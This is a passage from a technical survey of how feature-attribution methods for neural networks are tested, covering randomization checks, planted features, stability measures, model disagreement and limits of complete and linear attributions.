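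Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model. They recommend using the randomization test only to check whether randomization changes a method's attributions at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest that randomizing the layers from the bottom up might work better, since it removes the strong activations first.

### When two networks deserve the same heat map

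The test also assumes that the right attribution for a trained network differs from the right one for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ordinary image datasets often violate this assumption. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to its strokes. The same objection applies to shuffled labels, because a network that memorises them must still tell the digits apart.

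They treat the task as a confounding variable, since it determines both the images and the trained network. The effect of training on the heat map for an image x should then be averaged over the tasks t from which x could have come:

Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x),

where S is the heat map, M_t the network trained on task t and M′ the random network. If the only tasks are natural ones, this is the original test. Yona and Greenfeld add tasks for which the trained and random networks should give different maps:

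- They delete the bottom half of a digit with probability one half, and the network reports whether it is missing.
- They add a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to a digit. One network names the addition and another names the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- They place two small photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. The network reaches about 77% accuracy.

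Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. In the last two, both methods also highlighted the object that determined the label. This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it does not show that the method's heat maps are informative about an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where Adebayo and colleagues found almost no change. The evidence is also limited to visual inspection of example images for two methods. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test is probably too weak to separate existing methods.

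*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a more extreme example, in which each picture of a digit contains scattered noise whose strength encodes the digit. A trained network classifies over 99% of new images correctly and a random network does no better than chance, yet expected gradients gives the two almost the same heat map. The trained network's evidence is spread over the whole image, so a diffuse heat map is right for it. A tester who applied the randomization test mechanically would therefore wrongly reject the method.

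### Revised randomization tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements for the model randomization test. The smooth version averages the attributions for 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomized networks. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so noise contributes less to the apparent change in the attributions.

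On ImageNet, this procedure made the maps from gradient-based methods such as SmoothGrad and the plain gradient more similar before and after randomization, so these methods scored worse on the test. The score for guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that the procedure removes therefore explains only a small part of the original differences between methods.

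The efficient version compares no heat maps with each other. It sorts the scores into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random, (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained. For example, if 90% of the scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, ξ is 0.33. If randomization spreads them evenly over the two bins, ξ rises to 0.69 and the result is about 1.1. The reasoning is that a random network's output holds less information, so its explanation should look more disordered.

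Using entropy solves the problem with pairwise similarity but ignores where the scores are. If a heat map moved from one object to another but kept the same mix of high and low values, the efficient test would not detect the change. The test also reversed a well-known result by ranking guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Random scores, included as a lower bound, usually did worse than under the original test, but in some settings ε-LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad did worse than the random scores.

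To compare the tests, Hedström and colleagues checked whether each test's results stayed the same under small disturbances to the input or the weights and changed under large ones. They combined these checks into a score from 0 to 1. Over 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of attribution methods, the efficient version scored highest in nine, the smooth version in seven and the original in none. However, the scores ranged only from about 0.52 to 0.74, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs.

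Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree under randomization, so all of them pass the test as Binder and colleagues recommend using it. Passing is therefore weak evidence, since it shows only that something in the attribution responds to the weights, and a change in noise or sign is enough to pass. Failing is more informative, but only if the tester has reason to think that the correct attributions for the original and randomized networks differ.

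### Planting a feature and checking that the model uses it

In a planted-feature test, the tester adds a feature that predicts the label to the data, trains a network, confirms that the network relies on the feature, and measures how much of the attribution falls on it. The feature can be a patch, shape or object in an image, or a token in text.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified existing datasets in this way. They evaluated saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (parts of an input that a model selects as its evidence). They found several deficiencies and recommend testing new methods against known answers before people rely on them.

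The confirmation step matters because a feature that predicts the label is not necessarily one the network uses. Careful design can settle this from accuracy alone. Suppose that the label is a coin flip and only the planted feature reveals it. On any image where the prediction would be the same for both values of the feature, the network is right half the time. If the feature changes the prediction on a share p of new images, accuracy is at most

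p + (1 − p)/2.

An accuracy of 95% therefore requires p to be at least 90%. This proves that the network relies on the feature, but does not show how. A network might use one pixel of a patch or only its border, so the correct attribution is known for the patch as a whole but not for each pixel.

### The decoy digits

Decoy MNIST is a set of digit images altered so that the top left corner has brightness 255 · y/9, where y is the digit. The corner is black for a 0, has brightness 85 for a 3, and is white for a 9. On these images, an edge detector's heat map looked more sensible than the faithful heat map.

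Removing the patch shows that the network relies on it, but painting the corner black replaces the patch with the code for 0. A network that read only the corner would then classify every digit as 0 and be right about a tenth of the time. Swapping codes is a more informative test. If the network relies on the patch, painting the corner of a 3 with brightness 198, the code for 7, should change the prediction to 7.

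The choice of reference can decide whether a method passes. If the network reads only the corner, integrated gradients with a black reference gives the corner a score of zero in every picture of a 0, because the corner there is also black. The method therefore misses the planted feature on about a tenth of the images. Expected gradients avoids this when its references are training images. The test can also penalise the plain gradient for correctly measuring how the output responds to small changes, since the output may be saturated at the corner's current brightness.

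### Changing the right answer while keeping the image

Yona and Greenfeld's digits with added shapes have an advantage over a single planted patch because the region a method should highlight changes from the digit to the shape while the image stays the same. A method therefore cannot pass just by favouring bright or conspicuous areas.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) does this with photographs. It pastes cut-out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, at random places in scenes of ten kinds, such as bedrooms and corn fields. Each object is scaled to between a third and a half of the size of the scene. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, for 100,000 in all. Every image has an object label and a scene label, so researchers can train one network on each type of label. The pasted object should matter much more to the network trained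 on object labels than to the one trained on scene labels.

A second set of experiments varies how much the dog reveals about the scene. Its commonality k is the share of scene classes in which dogs appear:

| Commonality k | Scene classes with a dog | What a dog reveals about the scene |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 of 10 | the class |
| 0.5 | 5 of 10 | that it is one of five classes |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | nothing |

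There are ten such datasets, each with 10,000 images. As k rises, the dog becomes less useful to a network, so the attribution to the dog should fall. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the exact score should be.

However, a network may use a feature that carries no information about the label, as the linear models fitted to Hooker and colleagues' artificial data did. A network that classifies scenes might likewise respond to the dog to compensate for the part of the scene it covers. A tester who counts every high score on the dog as a false positive therefore needs to show separately that changing the dog does not change the network's output.

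### A system whose equations are known

In physics, the right answer can sometimes come from equations. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, use the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of a heated fluid that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. It has three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x),
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y,
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The system is a standard example of chaos because small differences in its starting state can grow quickly. Its path traces two lobes and crosses between them at irregular times. Higgs and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, with a typical error of 0.67%.

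They then computed what each attribution method would give if the network had learned the physics exactly. The plain gradient corresponds to the physical slopes. Gradient times input and LRP correspond to the slopes multiplied by the state, and integrated gradients and Shapley values correspond to the slopes averaged along a line from a reference.

These answers can differ greatly even when everything about the system is known. Take the rate of change of y at the state (2, 1, 20), where dy/dt = 2 · 8 − 1 = 15. With a reference of zero, the three calculations give:

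| Calculation | x | y | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 8 | −1 | −2 | 5 |
| Slope times value | 16 | −1 | −40 | −25 |
| Averaged slope times change | 36 | −1 | −20 | 15 |

The variable with the largest absolute value is x in the first and third rows and z in the second. Each row correctly measures a different quantity, and only the third row's values add up to the rate of change.

Higgs and colleagues found the same division in the forecasting network when they compared seven methods with the physical answers at 500 states. For every method except a version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions, score magnitudes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching physical answer and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Agreement on signs differed less, at 0.90 to 1.00 for matching answers and 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones. A benchmark that judged every method against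 one physical answer would mostly have measured which question each method addresses.

But the physical answers describe the Lorenz system, not the network. The plain gradient is the network's slope by definition, so where it differs from the physical slope, the network has learned the wrong slope and the attribution is still faithful. Higgs and colleagues therefore use the mismatches to judge how realistic the network is.

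For six of the seven methods, attributions agreed better with the matching answer at states where the system stretches small differences much more in one direction than in others (rank correlations between error and this unevenness were −0.46 to −0.80). These states lie mostly in the fast crossing between the lobes, where forecasts were somewhat worse. Within the lobes, errors grow slowly, so a network can forecast well even with the wrong slopes.

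Higgs and colleagues also report a larger example from Tian and colleagues, who compared the gradients of GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, with those of a conventional weather model. GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact, but they overstated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. An expert who rejected the heat map as physically implausible would have mistaken an error in the model for an error in the attribution.

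### From built cases to ordinary models

*AttributionLab (2023)* tests attribution methods in fully synthetic settings. It acknowledges that these may look primitive beside real datasets and the networks trained on them, but presents them as a controlled laboratory for examining a method before deployment. Because the settings are controlled, failures in them should be taken seriously. If a method misses a patch that determines the label, and neither the reference input nor the question being asked explains the miss, there is little reason to trust the method on a photograph where dozens of weaker clues overlap.

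Success with planted features carries over less well to ordinary networks. A planted feature is usually compact and often predicts the label perfectly. Ordinary networks combine many partial clues, some of which duplicate or cancel one another, and attribution methods disagree most in such cases. A test in which a single corner patch determines the prediction doesn't check how a method divides credit among several clues.

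The tester also knows where to look, so measuring how much attribution falls inside a known patch does not test whether someone could discover an unknown shortcut. Someone checking a hospital's classifier for one has to notice a suspicious area, recognise what it means and rule out harmless explanations. A highlighted corner might lead them to suspect a shortcut, but a correct heat map for the noise-coded digits would not, because it looks like the heat map of a network that has learned nothing.

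Artificial test cases are most useful when they resemble the intended use. Yona and Greenfeld suggest using partly synthetic images to compare methods task by task, instead of accepting or rejecting a method for all purposes. A team worried about hospital labels in the corners of X-rays could plant similar labels in its training images, retrain its network and see which method reveals them. The result would apply to shortcuts of that size and kind in networks trained that way. It would be much weaker evidence about a shortcut such as image contrast, which has no location.

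## Stability under small changes to the input or the model

Stability tests check whether an attribution method highlights the same part of two almost identical images, or the same part of one image for two networks trained on the same data. They compare attributions only with each other, so they don't require knowing which part is correct, as planted-feature tests do to check that an attribution highlights the right part.

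### Measures of stability

Let Φ(x) be the attribution at x and y a nearby input. Researchers use several measures:

- Max-sensitivity, Yeh and colleagues' measure, is the largest value of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ near x.
- The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, is the largest value of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, the change in the attribution per unit of change in the input.
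- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features at x that are still among the k highest at y.
- Relative stability, from Agarwal and colleagues in 2022, divides the change in the attribution by the change in the model's output or in its internal activations.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, write the output version of relative stability as

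max ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(y))/Φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(y)‖, ε),

where z is the list of logits and y ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The division by Φ(x) is done feature by feature, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. Lower values mean greater stability.

A model with two features shows how the measures behave:

F(x₁, x₂) = max(3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂).

At (1.01, 1) and at (1, 1.01) the output is 4.03. But the gradient is (3, 1) at the first input and (1, 3) at the second, because a different sum is the larger one. For this pair of inputs, the measures give:

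| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Change in the gradient | 2.83 |
| Change in the gradient divided by the change in the input | 200 |
| Overlap of the single top feature | 0 |
| Fractional change divided by the change in output, with ε = 0.01 | 211 |
| Fractional change divided by the fractional change in the two sums | 300 |

The value of 211 depends entirely on ε because the output did not change. With ε = 0.001 it would be about 2,100. Relative stability also gives small scores a large influence. The rise in x₂'s score from 1 to 3 counts as a 200% change, while the equal fall in x₁'s score from 3 to 1 counts as only 67%. The Lipschitz ratio has the weakness that it grows without limit as the two inputs approach the line x₁ = x₂, although the gradient never changes by more than 2.83.

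Integrated gradients is no more stable here. With reference (0, 0), it gives (3.03, 1) for one input and (1, 3.03) for the other. Each straight path from the reference stays on one side of the line x₁ = x₂, so the average gradient along it doesn't include the slopes on the other side.

### Changing the heat map but not the prediction

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) call an interpretation of an image classifier's prediction fragile if another image looks the same to people and gets the same predicted class but has a substantially different attribution. They searched for such images for the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, using CIFAR-10 and 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs.

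Ghorbani and colleagues limited how far any pixel could change and searched for changes that would do one of three things: lower the scores of the top pixels, move the centre of the heat map, or concentrate the scores in a chosen region. They scaled the absolute scores to add up to 1, so strengthening or weakening the whole heat map did not count as a change. All three attribution methods were fragile. In the published examples, the heat maps moved to areas people would not consider relevant, while the predicted class stayed the same. The researchers warn that this could matter to a doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy.

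These perturbations come from a deliberate search for the worst case, so they don't show how often ordinary camera noise would have the same effect. Even when the predicted class stays the same, its logit can fall a long way, and part of the change in the attribution may reflect that fall.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues explained the effect geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). Consider all the inputs that give the same output. They form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface is nearly flat, moving along it hardly turns the gradient. Where it bends sharply, a short move turns the gradient a long way, even though the output stays constant. For a smooth function and a small change δ,

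change in output ≈ ∇F · δ, and change in gradient ≈ Hδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. An image has thousands of pixels, so there are many directions δ in which the changes in output cancel. Some of these directions can still have a large Hδ.

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and all of the function's curvature is at the creases. The two-feature model has one crease, along x₁ = x₂. A large network has many, and Ghorbani and colleagues expect attributions to be most fragile near them.

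Bhusal and colleagues derive an exact bound for a network with a single unit, F(x) = h(w · x). Its gradient is h′(w · x) · w, so

‖∇F(y) − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ max|h″| · ‖w‖² · ‖y − x‖.

The bound for integrated gradients has a similar curvature term, which grows with the distance between the input and the reference. It also has a term that does not depend on curvature, max|h′| · ‖w‖ · ‖y − x‖, because contributions change with the input even in a linear model. For example, if F(x) = 3x and the reference is 0, moving x from 1 to 1.01 should raise the score from 3 to 3.03.

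The single-unit model cannot produce the most troubling kind of instability, a change in the relative sizes of the scores. Its gradient is always a multiple of w, so curvature can only change all the scores by the same factor. The searches by Ghorbani and colleagues produced changes in relative size, which require at least two units with different weights, as in the model with the crease.

A developer can also alter a model so that its attributions mislead people while its accuracy stays nearly the same, as Heo, Joo and Moon showed in 2019.

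### When an unstable attribution is correct

In the two-feature model, a constant attribution of (2, 2) would get the best possible score on max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate, but it is wrong on both sides of the crease. The gradient scores very badly on both measures but is correct, because the model's dependence on its features switches at the crease. Raising x₁ by 0.001 raises the output by 0.003 at (1.01, 1) but by only 0.001 at (1, 1.01).

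Comparing the attribution with the output narrows down the possible explanations, but rarely to one:

| Output | Attribution | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The model's behaviour is stable, or the attribution ignores the model |
| Steady | Changes | The model now depends on different features, or the attribution is faulty |
| Changes | Changes | The attribution follows the model, or it responds but credits the wrong features |
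| Changes | Steady | The model is locally linear and the scores are slopes, or the attribution ignores the model |

If a contribution method satisfies completeness and its reference is fixed, at least one score must change whenever the output does, because the scores add up to the output minus a constant.

Relative output stability penalises an attribution that changes while the output stays steady, but the two-feature model shows that such an attribution can be correct. To find out whether it is, a tester has to change individual features at both inputs and compare the effects on the output with the attribution scores, which is a test of faithfulness.

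The gradient at (1.01, 1) is faithful for tiny changes but misleading for changes of 0.1. It gives x₂ a slope of 1, but raising x₂ by 0.1 crosses the crease and raises the output by 0.28, not the 0.1 that this slope predicts. If a tester moves each feature by 0.1 in both directions and averages the two slopes, the results are 2.1 for x₁ and 1.9 for x₂.

### Averaging over noise and smoothing the activations

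SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives values close to these effective slopes. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each feature, it gives about (2.06, 1.94) at (1.01, 1) and (1.94, 2.06) at (1, 1.01). The change in attribution between the two inputs falls from 2.83 to 0.16. But the top-1 overlap is still 0, because the two features' scores are nearly tied and even a small change in them can switch which feature ranks first.

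Averaging helps here because the question is about larger changes. If the user cared about changes much smaller than the noise, averaging would hide a real dependence.

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed smoothing the network instead, by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function,

(1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)),

when computing the attribution. Softplus looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Its curvature is at most β/4, so a smaller β gives a gentler bend and a more stable gradient. The two-feature model equals x₁ + 3x₂ + ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), and with β = 5 its gradient at (1.01, 1) becomes (2.05, 1.95), almost the same as with SmoothGrad.

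The rounding also changes the output at that input from 4.03 to 4.16. The attribution is then exact only for the smoothed network, which is not the one making the predictions. A developer can avoid this mismatch by using the smoothed network for predictions too, if it is accurate enough.

### Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

Adversarial training is meant to make a network's predictions resist small changes to the input, but it also changes the network's attributions. For each training image, a search finds the small change that increases the network's error most, and the network then learns from the altered image. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that more robust networks have gradients that look more like the input image, which is evidence that the attributions are plausible. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation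 in Deep Learning* (2019) applied adversarial training to the heat maps directly and made them much more robust on handwritten digits, with little effect on accuracy.

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes attributions both stable and faithful. They compared three versions of each network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and an added smoothing block. The block blurs the activation grids from an early layer, combines them using learned weights and adds the result to the originals. They used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each result is an average over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

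Adding random noise to the images changed the heat maps from ordinary networks most. The maps changed less with adversarial training, and less still with the smoothing block. The results for relative output stability were different. The table also gives faithfulness scores from ROAD, the removal test that fills in missing pixels from their neighbours.

| Dataset and attribution | Instability relative to output (lower is better): ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing | ROAD (higher is better): ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
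|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IG | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, IG | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, IG | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

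Ordinary training had the best relative output stability in every row. Adversarial training made it worse, and the smoothing block only partly reversed this. A possible exception is integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 with smoothing, which the paper lists as 4.36 in one place and 4.16 in another. The lower value would beat ordinary training. On ImageNette, replacing the Gaussian blur with a simple local average lowered the gradient's value to 2.52, which is better than with ordinary training.

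Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes explanations fluctuate even when the logits barely change. This result could also come from the formula. An adversarially trained network's logits should move less when its input changes, which makes the denominator smaller. Its heat maps are also sparser, with more scores close to zero, and dividing by those scores increases the numerator. The measure could therefore get worse even if the attributions became steadier, as they did under random noise.

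The paper's ROAD scores mostly support its claim that smoothing preserves faithfulness, but the score for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.28 with smoothing. The scores also come from different networks, so a higher score may mean that the network relies on fewer pixels and is easier to explain, not that the attribution describes it more accurately.

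The more stable networks were considerably less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.9% with ordinary training to 80.8% with adversarial training and smoothing. On ImageNette, it fell from 96.3% to 66.6%. Accuracy on deliberately altered images rose from 4.8% to 53.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 1.6% to 13.5% on ImageNette. In one study, 65 graduate students rated whether the networks' heat maps provided sufficient information. Their ratings, which again measure plausibility, averaged 3.33 out of 5 for the smoothed networks and 2.08 for the ordinary ones.

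This remedy produces a different network, so it cannot help someone who needs to explain an existing one. It is an option for people still choosing how to train a network, if they think steadier heat maps and greater robustness are worth the lost accuracy.

### Equally accurate models that rank features differently

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs can therefore produce equally accurate models that rely on different features, especially when features are strongly correlated.

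Suppose a model is trained to predict x₁ + x₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98. One training run produces 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and another produces 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. Each model is off by half the difference between the features, which gives a mean squared error of 0.01, compared with the target's variance of 3.96. The gradient equals each model's coefficients exactly, so it correctly ranks x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second.

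Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, dated 22 May 2026. It concerns the overall importance of each feature across a dataset, such as its average absolute Shapley value, and asks for a ranking with three properties:

- Faithful: if a model's importance scores put feature j above feature k, so does the ranking.
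- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model scores j higher and another scores k higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. If a ranking is complete, it must put one of the two features first, say j. If it is also stable, it puts j first for every model. But some model scores k higher, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

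The assumption holds if the two features are interchangeable, so that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and if the training method treats them identically. Then, for every model in which j ranks higher, there is an equally accurate one in which k does. If exact ties never occur, each feature ranks first in half of all training runs, so any fixed ranking is wrong for half of the models.

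The proof is valid, but the result nearly restates its assumption. If two models rely on different features, no single ranking can describe both. "Faithful" also has a narrow meaning here, since the ranking only has to match the scores, which could themselves be wrong. Caraker and colleagues checked the formal results with Lean, a proof checker. The check confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't test whether the assumptions describe real training.

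Correlation alone is not enough to make two features swap ranks. On a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between training runs. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in 2%. On a loan dataset, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 and never swapped.

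The paper is less clear about how much the effects of two features must differ for their ranking to be stable. In its simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the ranking flips in 48% of cases according to one table and in none according to another.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging each feature's importance over them, and reporting a tie when the averages cannot be told apart. They call the method DASH. To order two features correctly 95% of the time, the number of models M must be at least about

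2.71 · σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between training runs. For the two measurements of tumour size, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120.

The paper reports faster convergence for this pair. The flip rate was 44.8% with one model, 29.8% with averages of 25 models and zero with averages of 50. But the experiment had only 50 models in total. Unless they were drawn with replacement, every average of 50 used the same models, so the flip rate had to be zero.

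Averaging attributions across models also changes what they describe. If the deployed model is f = x₁ and an equally accurate alternative is g = x₂, the averaged scores for x₁ and x₂ are equal, although f ignores x₂. Caraker and colleagues describe their method as explaining what a class of models learns, and advise anyone debugging a particular model to use that model's own scores, with a warning about instability.

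This makes their lending example less convincing. They simulated loan decisions with 25 models and found that the top reason for refusal depended on the choice of model for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants. They recommend averaged attributions for the notices sent to applicants. But those notices must give the lender's actual reasons, and a notice based on an average over other models could list a factor the deployed model did not use.

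A lender could avoid the conflict by averaging the models' predictions as well. Integrated gradients satisfies linearity, so when 25 models share a reference, the average of their signed scores equals the attribution for a model that averages their outputs. DASH averages absolute scores and leaves the deployed model unchanged, so it does not have this property.

### How far the evidence covers neural networks

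Most of the paper's experiments use gradient-boosted decision trees. In a survey that used only tree models, 68% of 77 public datasets had at least one correlated pair of features whose order flipped in more than 10% of training runs.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks on the breast cancer data and scored the features with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 (87%) flipped order more than 10% of the time, compared with 162 (37%) for trees. Sampling error explains little of this, since only 47 pairs flipped that often when they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on a single network.

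The networks do seem to differ, but interchangeable features cannot be the only reason. By the paper's count, 301 of the pairs in this dataset (about 69%) are within correlated groups. At least 79 of the unstable pairs must therefore be outside those groups, where the theorem does not apply.

Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model DistilBERT five times and compared the attention weights of neighbouring tokens. For 14.5% of the token pairs, the order flipped more than 10% of the time. They call this result preliminary because attention weights are not Shapley values and tokens do not form correlated groups as table columns do. None of their neural-network experiments used gradient-based attributions, so they do not measure how often integrated gradients would rank features differently for two equally accurate networks.

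## What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

Suppose two models, f and g, each have one feature, x, with an input of 1 and a reference of 0. The first is f(x) = x. The second, g, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls with a slope of −2, passing through 1 at x = 1. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 in both models, because each output is 1 higher at the input than at the reference. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8.

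Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which way the output will move. Knowing the prediction doesn't help, since it is 1 for both functions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every attribution method that is complete (its scores add up to the difference in output) and linear (its scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model). Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

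### Reading an attribution as a hypothesis test

The theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two claims about the model near x. One claim might be that the output rises when a feature increases by up to some amount δ, and the rival claim that it falls. The user applies a rule that takes the whole attribution and picks one of the claims, possibly with some randomness. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

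- Specificity is the probability of keeping the first claim when it is true, for the model on which the rule does worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability of choosing the rival claim when that is true, again for the worst model.

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attribution and always keeps the first claim has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one who tosses a coin has 1/2 for each. For any rule that ignores the attribution, the two numbers add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for complete and linear methods,

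specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In the worst case, then, no way of reading the attribution beats random guessing.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the reference must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image does if the question is about slightly brighter or darker pixels, and a reference distribution does if some of its inputs are far enough away. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with a wide range of outputs elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because each feature's slope is the same everywhere and can be recovered by dividing the feature's score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

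### Two models with one attribution

The proof constructs a pair of models that behave differently near x but have the same attribution. For one feature, it works like this:

1. Choose one function that rises near x and another that falls.
2. Leave both unchanged inside the neighbourhood. Outside it, bend each function until its output at the reference is lower than its output at x by the same amount s.
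3. By completeness, the feature now scores s in both models.

Suppose the user's rule keeps the first claim with probability p when given this attribution. It then keeps the claim with probability p for both models, although the claim is true of only one. The specificity is therefore at most p and the sensitivity at most 1 − p.

The functions f and g are such a pair for changes of up to 0.1, since g bends at 0.75, well outside that range. The example extends to several features if we add the same functions of the other features to both models. Integrated gradients and SHAP score each feature in such a sum as though its own function were the whole model, so each feature gets the same score in both models.

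The amount s can be anything. A function that falls from 0 to −1 at x = 0.5 and climbs back to 0 at the input, x = 1, has a score of 0 but a slope of 2 at the input. A user who took the score to mean that the model ignores this feature locally would be wrong.

With a reference distribution, the functions have to be changed so that their average outputs over the references match. If only 1% of the references lie outside the neighbourhood, shifting the score by 1 means changing the output on those references by about 100. The theorem covers models with such large changes in output because it covers every model in the class, but training is less likely to produce them.

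The plain gradient is not complete and doesn't use a reference, so changing the function far from x does not affect it. At x = 1, f has slope 1 and g has slope −2, and both signs are correct. The sign of a nonzero slope correctly shows whether the output rises or falls for small enough changes in x.

How small a change in the input must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model. If a function has a slope of 1 at x but peaks at x + 0.01 and then drops steeply, the gradient at x gives the wrong direction for an increase of 0.1, and it doesn't show where the peak is.

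### How often the sign is wrong on average

A worst-case theorem says little about typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider models drawn at random. Let

f(x) = ax² − x,

where a follows a standard normal distribution, and let the input be 1. The slope there is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. If X′ is a random reference, the score is

f(1) − E[f(X′)] = a(1 − E[X′²]) − 1 + E[X′].

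Suppose the references have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, for example if they are −0.87 or 0.87 equally often. The score is then 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. The score has the wrong sign whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

An error rate of 31% is no better than always answering "the output falls" without computing anything. The score is almost always negative, because a standard normal variable exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000.

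The error rate depends heavily on where the references are:

| References | Mean | Mean square | Score is positive when a exceeds | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.87 or 0.87 | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 31% |
| All at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15% |
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 6% |
| All at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.53 | under 1% |

The last row conflicts with the proposition as printed. The proposition's only condition on the references concerns the average of a power of X′. In this example that average is the mean square, and a single reference at 0.9 satisfies the condition. But the proof also sets the mean to 0. With that condition added, the proposition is a fair warning about references spread widely around zero, but it doesn't apply to references concentrated near the input. Those references give nearly the right sign for the same reason the gradient does, though they represent absence poorly.

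### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on two practical tasks. The first is recourse, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better outcome. The second is deciding whether the model depends on a feature at all, which helps in finding spurious features. They used eight datasets, retrained a network ten times on each, and checked the conclusions drawn from attributions on 20 test examples. These tests need no human judges, because running the network on changed inputs gives the right answer.

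Local methods, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, could do better than the complete and linear methods on tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images.

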